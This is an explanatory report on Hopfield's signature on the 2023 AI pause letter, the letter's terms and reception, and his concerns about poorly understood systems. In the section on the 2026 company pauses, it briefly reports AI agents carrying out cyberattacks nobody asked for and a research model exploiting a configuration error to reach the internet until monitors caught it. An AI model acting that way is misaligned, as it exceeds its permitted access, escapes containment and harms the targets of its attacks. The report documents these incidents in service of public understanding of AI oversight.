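# John Hopfield's signature on the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

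## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and what came of it?

John Hopfield, an American physicist and emeritus professor at Princeton University, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on artificial neural networks. In 2023 his name appeared among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. FLI's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

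Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted some AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (FLI, 2023). The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

### The requests

The letter's central request was that every AI laboratory immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Training is the computation that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to data, before anyone can use the finished model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based the request on a statement by OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their computing grew.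 FLI responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter does not list the key actors or give a method of verification, though FLI added in its FAQ that only a very small number of developers could train such systems.

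FLI also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard is stricter than the precedent FLI cites in a footnote, the OECD's AI principles, which only require that systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Meanwhile, researchers should work on making existing systems more accurate, safe, robust and "interpretable", meaning that people can work out what goes on inside them. Interpretability is the item closest to the worry that Hopfield later voiced.

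The last group of requests was for governments as much as for companies, and FLI wanted work on it to go on in parallel with the rest:

- new and capable regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and records of provenance, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
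- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would bring, especially to democracy

The Future of Life Institute stated explicitly in the letter that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Research could continue, as could the sale and use of all systems already on the market, including GPT-4. The institute compared its proposal to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had stopped certain experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference scientists and government experts agreed on which ones to prohibit and on rules for doing the rest safely.

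### The trouble with "more powerful than GPT-4"

A laboratory cannot test a model's abilities against the threshold before training it, so a rule about training needs a measure that is available beforehand. The Future of Life Institute proposed the total computation used in a training run, which it said most researchers accepted as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system would be. A pause could then cover every run above a certain amount. This measure is practical because developers have to plan their computation in order to book and pay for the chips.

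FLI did not name an amount of computation, however, and outsiders could not look it up because OpenAI had left the figure for GPT-4 out of its technical report. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, FLI described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but a model's size is different from both its ability and the computation used to train it. A fixed amount of computation also becomes a less accurate measure of ability as methods improve, because developers can match GPT-4 with a smaller training run or build a stronger model while staying just under the limit. This would probably have mattered little over six months, but it would have mattered a lot over several years.

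### Objections and replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". This seems a fair description of the letter, which sets one threshold without a figure and doesn't say which parts of training carry the risk. FLI gave some of the detail elsewhere, in the FAQ of 31 March and in *Policymaking in the Pause*, a set of policy recommendations published on 12 April. Altman also complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said the company was not doing so and would not "for some time". But if so, OpenAI would have given up rather little by publicly promising to hold off for six months, and it still made no such promise.

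Bill Gates declined to sign, saying he did not think that "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". The Future of Life Institute had tried to avoid a pause by only one group by asking for all key actors to take part. In the FAQ, it guessed that the laboratories would themselves like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a joint public commitment would relieve. It added that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up.

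That last claim is less plausible now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. With leads that small, a company that paused alone for six months could expect to lose its lead over American rivals and perhaps most of its lead over China. Gates's objection therefore carries weight against any pause that leaves somebody out, and FLI's only way to include everyone was to appeal to governments.

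The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others made a different complaint, that FLI was being sensationalist. They argued that the letter drew attention to a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" and away from the problems AI was already causing. The letter itself cites a paper that Gebru co-wrote, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as the first item in its list of supporting research. FLI replied that the two concerns were compatible. It named discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to workers as harms that deserved attention, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

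The letter's text partly supports FLI. Its opening paragraphs list propaganda and job losses among the dangers, and the liability and auditing it calls for would help people harmed by existing systems. But the pause would have applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so every biased system then in use would have kept running.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, did not sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little". He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but he wanted a pause with no end date. He argued that the danger begins when AI becomes more intelligent than people, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie.

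The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that putting its governance measures in place would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and wrote that the pause could help build the political will for them. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when to end it, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer wanted a short pause or the start of a much longer one.

### What followed

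No general pause took place. The laboratories kept training larger models, no government imposed a moratorium, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI observed that companies had instead spent heavily on infrastructure for even bigger systems. The letter may have had more effect on politicians. Within days, FLI pointed out that UNESCO was using it to press member states on AI ethics, and some press coverage later credited it with creating new urgency in governments. It is hard to say how much of that urgency the public's first encounter with ChatGPT would have produced anyway.

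In 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, usually understood as AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Whereas the pause letter had asked for a pause of a stated length, the statement would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support for it. The target also changed, from anything more powerful than a product people could already buy to a kind of system that nobody had built. FLI's position was now much closer to Yudkowsky's. FLI lists 134,015 signatories for the statement, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

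### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace. Neither was endorsing the 2023 letter, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then". He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether an AI system reliably does what its developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

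This argument is plausible for laboratory research. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the letter, because legislators could have set up a regulator or an auditing regime without waiting for stronger models to study. Amodei's own reasons for slowing down were recent. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face.

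OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI gave this account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarised in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had already paused once that summer, as Heath reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

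Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

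OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days and Anthropic's delay has so far lasted six weeks, less than a quarter of the minimum of about twenty-six weeks that FLI's letter asked for. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, which may well be true of the commercial cost.

The letter also required a pause to be public. By the reported dates, the public learned late of both the start and the end of OpenAI's 2026 pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the halt on 26 September and dated the decision to 25 September, about five days after the start date the company later gave. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the news that training had resumed came on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart.

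Verification was weaker still. OpenAI had said that it would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, which left the company to judge whether it had met its own condition. It brought in outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is dated 16 November, more than six weeks after the pause ended. Anthropic did better. In September Amodei had committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun by the end of November. Evaluators with such access ought to be able to see whether a large training run has started. Anthropic's arrangement is probably the closest either company came to meeting one of the letter's terms.

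FLI had wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the time writing shared protocols, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used it to change their own practices. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, and EconoTimes describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers such measures nowhere near enough. He argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while trying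 to set an example on safety, and so draws other companies into competing on both.

Neither pause included all key actors, since each covered only the company that announced it. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, but warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He still opposes a pause as such, and in November he again called it "infeasible and undesirable".

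The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if a pause could not be enacted quickly. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. Condon reported that Trump told journalists afterwards that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

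## How do we know that Hopfield signed, and how was it reported after his Nobel Prize?

Hopfield almost certainly signed the pause letter. His name was near the top of the list by 29 March 2023, and in October 2024 FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said publicly that Hopfield had signed. Aguirre's statement is the better evidence, because pranksters added several famous people's names to the list in its first days. Hopfield has made no known public comment on why he signed.

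### The entry on the list

e-Discovery Team's blog post *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (29 March 2023) reproduces the letter's list of signatories, including the entry "John J Hopfield, Princeton University, Professor Emeritus, inventor of associative neural networks". Associative memory, which Hopfield described in 1982, lets a network recover a whole stored pattern from a part of it. The same entry appears in a trade site's reprint, EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, and on a personal blog, in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter*, which lists Hopfield 14th, between the chief executive of Getty Images and the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

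These sites all copied FLI's list, so they count as one piece of evidence. They show that Hopfield's entry was on the list very early and that it described the right man, though anyone could have looked up the description.

FLI seems to have arranged the top of the list by hand. Craig Peters of Getty Images appears both 13th and 68th in Career Settler's copy, but the 29 March copy doesn't have the higher entry. Somebody at FLI probably moved Peters up and forgot to delete the old entry. If so, somebody presumably also looked at Hopfield's entry before leaving it so near the top.

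The press seems to have paid Hopfield little attention at the time. Kahn (2023), in Fortune's report of 29 March, led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, then turned to Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Brandon Gorrell, who wrote about the list of signatories for Pirate Wires, discussed seven of the names, but not Hopfield's. This isn't surprising, since the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories by 31 March, and an emeritus physicist was much less newsworthy than Musk.

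### False signatures

Gorrell reported that Sam Altman's and Bill Gates's names appeared at the top of the list before the letter's press embargo ended. Altman's was especially odd, since he would have been calling on his own company to pause. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. But Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have reached the top of the list too.

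In April, Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* cited The Guardian's report that the roughly 1,800 names had also included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

Xi's entry was an obvious joke, but LeCun's was believable because he is a pioneer of neural networks, like Hopfield, and had signed an earlier FLI letter on AI research. So Hopfield's being a plausible signatory is only weak evidence that he signed. His high position on the list doesn't prove much by itself either, since the false entries for Altman and Gates had also been high on it.

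The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded by holding back new names while its staff caught up on checking signatures. According to Gorrell, it stated in a notice above the list, which then had over 1,100 names, that the signatures near the top were "all independently and directly verified". Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that vetting was continuing. The next day, FLI explained that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish. It said that every signatory at the top of the list was now genuine.

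FLI didn't define "the top", but 14th out of more than 1,100 should count by any reasonable definition. Still, FLI was vouching for its own list. Outside checks covered very few people. Gorrell mentions that a Reuters reporter, Krystal Hu, confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, but relied on FLI's president, Max Tegmark, for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now describes a fuller procedure for its open letters, in which every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. FLI labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration of signing. These checks may not all have been in place in March 2023, when a signature in Ja Rule's name got through.

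### FLI's confirmation in 2024

The strongest confirmation is Aguirre's *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* (2024), published on 10 October, two days after the Nobel announcement. Aguirre congratulated the laureates and wrote that Hopfield had signed the open letter in March 2023.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had an interest in claiming a new Nobel laureate as a supporter, but Aguirre had personally dealt with the fake signatures in 2023 and knew how embarrassing another one would be. Hopfield was also speaking to journalists that week and could easily have denied signing. FLI gives an address on the letter's page for anyone listed in error, and Hopfield had had eighteen months to use it. Aguirre doesn't say how FLI checked the signature, so somebody else may have submitted the name and Hopfield never objected, though that seems very unlikely.

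Aguirre is less reliable on what Hopfield signed. He describes the letter as calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems "until they could be safely and securely developed and deployed". The letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months" and set no condition for ending it. Aguirre's wording would commit the signatories to an open-ended pause, which would be permanent if nobody ever worked out how to make such systems safe.

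There is some basis for the paraphrase. Earlier in the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that nobody should build powerful AI before people could be confident that it would do good and that they could handle the dangers. Someone who took that sentence seriously might well want the pause to last until people had that confidence. But the letter states this as a general principle, and its request for a pause specifies a number of months. By October 2024 Aguirre was describing something closer to the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI would propose a year later. A reader who knew the letter only from Aguirre's statement would think that Hopfield had endorsed more than he did.

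### Reports after the prize

On the day of the award, before Aguirre's statement, the Associated Press (AP) reported that Hopfield had "signed early petitions by researchers calling for strong control of the technology". ABC News carried the report as *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*. AP had spoken to Hopfield that day, but it didn't attribute this information to him or name any of the petitions.

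Gizmodo's *Nobel Prize Goes to 'Godfathers of AI'* identifies the pause letter more clearly, calling Hopfield "one of the most notable signatories" of a 2023 letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He was a Nobel laureate by then, but in March 2023 reporters had treated other signatories as more notable.

Gizmodo also claims that both laureates have said that progress "needs to be constrained for the sake of humanity". The article supports this with quotations for Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the prize, but cites only the signature for Hopfield, and so treats his agreement with a text by FLI's staff as his own remark. It also loosely describes the request as a pause in the "development" of generative AI, not just in training.

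Other coverage left the letter out. Fortune had covered it at least twice in March 2023, but in the magazine's article on the prize, *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, Meyer (2024) discusses Hopfield only as a scientist. Meyer calls Hinton "by far the better-known of the two" and describes Hinton's warnings about AI at some length. The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper at Hopfield's university, had a better chance to ask him about the signature when it and two other student papers interviewed him after the prize. Its *Q&A with 2024 Nobel Laureate, Professor Emeritus John Hopfield* covers his parents, his thesis adviser and his move from physics towards biology. It includes his opinion that machine learning is too narrow for an undergraduate major, but nothing about the dangers of AI.

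### Were there other petitions?

AP's plural, "petitions", suggests that Hopfield signed at least one more. The pause letter is the only one that anybody has confirmed. The other obvious candidates are these:

- **The 2015 letter on AI research.** The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has a list of prominent signatories that includes Hinton, LeCun and Stephen Hawking. Hopfield isn't on it, though he could be among the other names, as the letter has 11,251 signatures in all. It would fit AP's description badly in any case, because it recommends research on making AI beneficial and asks for no controls.
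- **The Asilomar principles.** These fit better. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their number or quality. They have 5,720 signatures, and whether one of them is Hopfield's is unclear.
- **The May 2023 statement on extinction.** Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton is the first signatory. Hopfield is not among the first two hundred, which include many people far less eminent in the field than he is.
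- **The 2025 statement on superintelligence.** In its announcement the Future of Life Institute named Hinton and four other Nobel laureates: Beatrice Fihn, Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather and Daron Acemoğlu. The Center for AI Safety counted five laureates among the signatories in its newsletter. The two figures match, so Hopfield had apparently not signed when the statement came out. He may have done so since.
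- **The October 2026 letter on containment.** About 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, picks out Hinton and Bengio as signatories, which leaves open whether Hopfield was one of the others.

The last two came after AP's report, so they can't explain it, but they are relevant to whether Hopfield made a habit of signing such letters. There is no sign that he did. AP may have known of a petition that nobody else has connected with him, but it seems more likely that a reporter wrote "petitions" with only the pause letter in mind.

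### Hinton and the pause letter

Hinton, by contrast, has signed several letters. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says he signed two on autonomous weapons, in 2013 and 2015, and mentions Hopfield only as the other winner of the prize. Gizmodo reports that Hinton also signed a 2024 letter urging California's governor to enact a bill on AI companies' liability for catastrophes.

But Hinton does not seem to have signed the pause letter. His name is missing from the first 237 entries in Career Settler's copy, where FLI would surely have put such a famous researcher. Also, when Aguirre praises both men for raising the alarm, he says that Hopfield signed the letter and that Hinton left Google two months later. FLI would hardly have left out Hinton's signature if it had one.

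Hinton's job may explain why his name is not on the list. He still worked for Google in March 2023, and AP reported that he left so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. But three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, are among the first 25 names: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI.

Hopfield had no employer of that kind to worry about, but he gave no explanation for signing either. Some less famous signatories did comment. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told the university's Shani Murray that he had signed on the first day and had "some doubts" about whether a real pause was achievable. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". Hopfield may have had reservations like Baldi's.

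## Does the signature fit his concern about poorly understood systems?

Hopfield and FLI describe the problem with AI in very similar terms but differ more on the remedy. In the remarks journalists published after his Nobel Prize, Hopfield asked for a better understanding of AI systems and didn't mention a pause.

### What Hopfield said in 2024

Most of his known remarks on the subject come from a press conference at Princeton University on 8 October 2024, the day of the Nobel announcement, which he joined by video from England. The fullest account is from the AFP news agency, in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create*. Hopfield said that as a physicist he was "very unnerved by something which has no control" and by not understanding it well enough to work out its limits. He said modern AI systems looked like "absolute marvels", but it bothered him that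 people don't know how they work. He called understanding "an essential need of the field" and thought Hinton would agree.

Hopfield compared AI with nuclear physics and biological engineering, two technologies he had watched develop that could do both good and harm. In Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), he said that AI is now where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists set ethical guardrails for it.

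His reason for expecting surprises comes from physics. A collective (or emergent) property of a system arises from the interactions of its parts and is not evident from any part alone. Freezing is an example, since a single water molecule can't freeze. Gilpin (2024), in *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*, quotes Hopfield as saying that large and complex systems can have properties "which you can't possibly intuit" from the particles in them. He worried that in AI "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works".

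He used the example of ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is engineered to help soldiers cope with mud but ends up freezing the world's oceans. The example suits his point well because ice-nine is ordinary water in a different stable arrangement, so nobody could discover it by examining one molecule, and a single crystal can convert the rest.

Some of what he said was about power more than ignorance, and that worry would remain even if somebody understood the system perfectly. Tomlinson (2024), in *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that he was "worried about a world of control" and brought up George Orwell's *1984*. He imagined something that announces it is faster and bigger than you and asks whether you can live with it peacefully. In Tomlinson's transcription it adds "I can also run you". Caltech's has "outrun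 you", but Tomlinson's version makes better sense in an answer about control.

In his Nobel Prize interview, Hopfield said he shared Hinton's worries. He said that when something is very powerful and you don't understand why, you don't know how to control it, "or if control is an issue". Skuse (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, compares this with Hinton's interview, in which Hinton spoke of an "existential threat" from AI taking over. Skuse calls Hopfield "equally outspoken", but Hopfield seems more tentative, since he was unsure whether control was a problem.

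Hopfield had a bigger audience for his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view*, in December 2024. His slides cover his teachers, the choice of problems and how mind emerges from brain, but not the dangers of AI. He returned to that subject in July 2025, when he discussed his greatest fears about AI with host Adam Smith in *John Hopfield*, an episode of the podcast Nobel Prize Conversations.

An article Hopfield wrote about ten years before the prize helps to explain the unease. The blog post *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes its claim that the central idea of physics was that "the world is understandable". On this view, you should be able to take anything apart and work out how its parts relate. Neural networks are frustrating by that standard, because an engineer can read every number inside one and still not know why it behaves as it does.

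### A hidden property in eight units

Hopfield's own 1982 model shows how something unwanted can get into a system whose parts are all simple. Nobel Prize Outreach's *John J. Hopfield* traces the model to physicists' work on how a system's many small parts affect the whole. The network stores each memory at a low point in its energy landscape and recalls it by moving downhill from a nearby starting point, as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) explains. But the landscape can also have low points where nobody stored a memory.

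The following example is invented for illustration and is not Hopfield's. Take eight units, each with the value +1 or −1, and store the patterns A, B and C in the table below. The weight of the connection between units i and j is

wᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ + CᵢCⱼ

and no unit connects to itself. Units 1 and 2, for example, have the same sign in A and in B but opposite signs in C, so their weight is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. To update a unit, multiply every other unit's value by the weight of its connection, add up the results, and give the unit the sign of the total. A pattern is stable if every unit's input already has the same sign as the unit, because then no update changes anything.

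| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Majority of A, B and C | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Inputs when the network is in A | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Inputs when it is in the majority pattern | +9 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

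Both rows of inputs come from one formula. Call the network's current state s, and let A·s be the number of units where A and s agree minus the number where they differ. The input to unit i is then

Aᵢ(A·s) + Bᵢ(B·s) + Cᵢ(C·s) − 3sᵢ

where the last term removes the unit's connection to itself. If the network is in A, then A·s is 8. B and C each agree with A at four units and differ at four, so their terms are zero. The input is 8Aᵢ − 3Aᵢ, or 5 times the unit's value, and A is stable. The same goes for B and C.

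The majority pattern gives each unit the sign it has in at least two of the three stored patterns. It agrees with each stored pattern at six units and differs at two, so A·s, B·s and C·s are all 4. At the first and last units, all three stored patterns have the same sign, and the input has size 12 − 3 = 9. At the other six, they split two to one, and the input has size 4 − 3 = 1. Every input has the right sign, so although nobody stored the majority pattern, it is stable too.

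The network can easily end up in the majority pattern by accident. Suppose it starts in A with unit 4 wrong, and the units update one at a time in random order. If unit 4 updates before unit 5, its input of +5 corrects the mistake and the network recovers A. If unit 5 updates first, its input of +1 flips it, and the network then stays in the majority pattern permanently. No other unit changes in the meantime, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

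Of the network's 256 possible states, 14 are stable. Three are the stored patterns, three are those patterns with every sign reversed, and eight are blends like the majority pattern.

Hopfield knew about such states by 1983, when he, Feinstein and Palmer published a method for removing them, which they called "unlearning". The method lets the network settle from a random start and then weakly applies the storage rule in reverse to the state it reaches. In the example, one can unlearn the majority pattern by subtracting, from the weight between each pair of units i and j, a fifth of the product of the pattern's values at those units. The inputs of size 1 then become inputs of size 0.4 with the wrong sign, so the pattern is no longer stable. A, B and C stay stable because their inputs keep the right sign and a size of at least 4.4.

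Modern models are very different from this small network. They have billions of weights or more, which training adjusts gradually, and a language model produces text step by step instead of settling into a stored pattern. But in both, the interesting behaviour comes from the network as a whole. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* points out that single artificial neurons do only elementary computations, yet in large numbers and with enough data they acquire abilities "seemingly out of nowhere". A modern model has far too many states to list and check for unwanted ones, as anyone can do with the small network's 256.

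### His words and the letter's

The letter matches Hopfield's concern most closely on understanding. FLI wrote that AI laboratories were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Hopfield also connected not understanding a system with not being able to control it. FLI warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and Hopfield described the same thing as a hidden collective property. The letter's question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" resembles his description of a bigger, faster thing that wants to live alongside people.

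Hopfield and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also agree on the direction of research, though Hopfield's focus is narrower. FLI wanted developers to improve eight qualities in existing systems, including interpretability, while Hopfield singled out understanding.

On everything else, the letter goes well beyond Hopfield's remarks. In his reported comments of 2024, he didn't discuss propaganda or job losses, or call for a pause or for regulators. He had an opening to do so, since the question that prompted his long answer mentioned Hinton's warnings about unregulated AI, according to Tomlinson. Hinton said that same day that governments should force large companies to provide computing facilities for safety research. Hopfield came closest to a policy demand when he drew a comparison with the guardrails on gene editing.

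Other signatories' answers suggest that nobody should assume Hopfield agreed with the parts of the letter he never mentioned. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and reported the results in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They contacted the first hundred with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

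Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and few said they signed because they agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read it all. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and thought a famous letter would do that. Some did mean what they signed. James Koppel, who worries most about extinction, thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

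The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may be more eager than other signers to explain their reservations. Hopfield isn't among the participants whom Struckman and Kupiec thank by name, though some remained anonymous. But even if a much smaller share of all signers had doubts, a signature would still be weak evidence that someone agreed with any particular sentence.

Most of the participants did share Hopfield's worry. Struckman and Kupiec traced nearly all the fears they heard to poor interpretability. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University, spoke of systems "beyond the level of complexity that we can understand and control". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), remembered enjoying it when his early systems did unexpected things, but this seemed less "cool" to him once such systems were available to the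 world. This makes it quite plausible that someone with Hopfield's concern would sign despite doubts about the pause.

### Does poor understanding justify a pause?

Concern about poorly understood systems doesn't by itself justify a pause, since people use many things that nobody fully understands. The case for a pause also depends on the possible harm being severe and hard to undo, and on the pause achieving something. FLI's footnote on technologies that society has paused lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. These examples are mixed, since the main objection to eugenics is that it is morally wrong.

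Recombinant DNA research, which FLI also cited, is a better precedent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different kinds of organism, and no one knew the risks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). The biochemist Paul Berg had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria when he found that other scientists were preparing similar experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg's committee met at MIT in April 1974 and asked all researchers to hold off on experiments with animal tumour viruses and on those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

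The committee published its request for a pause in July 1974. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end, according to their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The pause had then lasted about seven months, close to the six that FLI later asked for.

Hopfield's part in this is hard to establish because Princeton University doesn't name the body he served on or give the year. He had turned from physics to biology in about 1970 and was a professor at Princeton until 1980, so the "gene editing" in the university's account is probably recombinant DNA. If so, he had seen scientists agree to restrict their own field while its dangers were still unknown, and a pause may have seemed less outlandish to him than to many computer scientists.

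The precedent supports a voluntary pause better than a moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, legislators proposed various legal controls on the research in the 1970s, but none became law. Scientists regulated themselves under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. No funder has similar power over the large AI companies. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees this self-regulation as the real legacy of Asilomar. An obvious weakness is that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work", as Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended, told Greenfieldboyce.

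One objection to the argument for a pause is that useful technologies have often come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Hopfield tends to see the science as coming first. At the time of the prize, he said that new technology rests on science that people did much earlier out of curiosity. His own work fits that description, though he has also said that people don't know how modern AI systems function.

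The usual reply is that people could learn from steam engine failures because boilers exploded one at a time. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Ice-nine is such a failure, since nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Much therefore depends on whether AI's worst failures would be more like a burst boiler or ice-nine. That is hard to tell without knowing a system's limits. The uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the worst case is likely.

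Six months is probably too short to understand anything so complicated, but a pause in AI could still have been worthwhile if laboratories had used it to agree on tests and containment. In the seven months before Asilomar, biologists didn't find out how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but the episode led to precautions that didn't depend on knowing. Under the later NIH guidelines, for example, the strictest class of host bacteria had to pass safety tests in which researchers fed them to animals.

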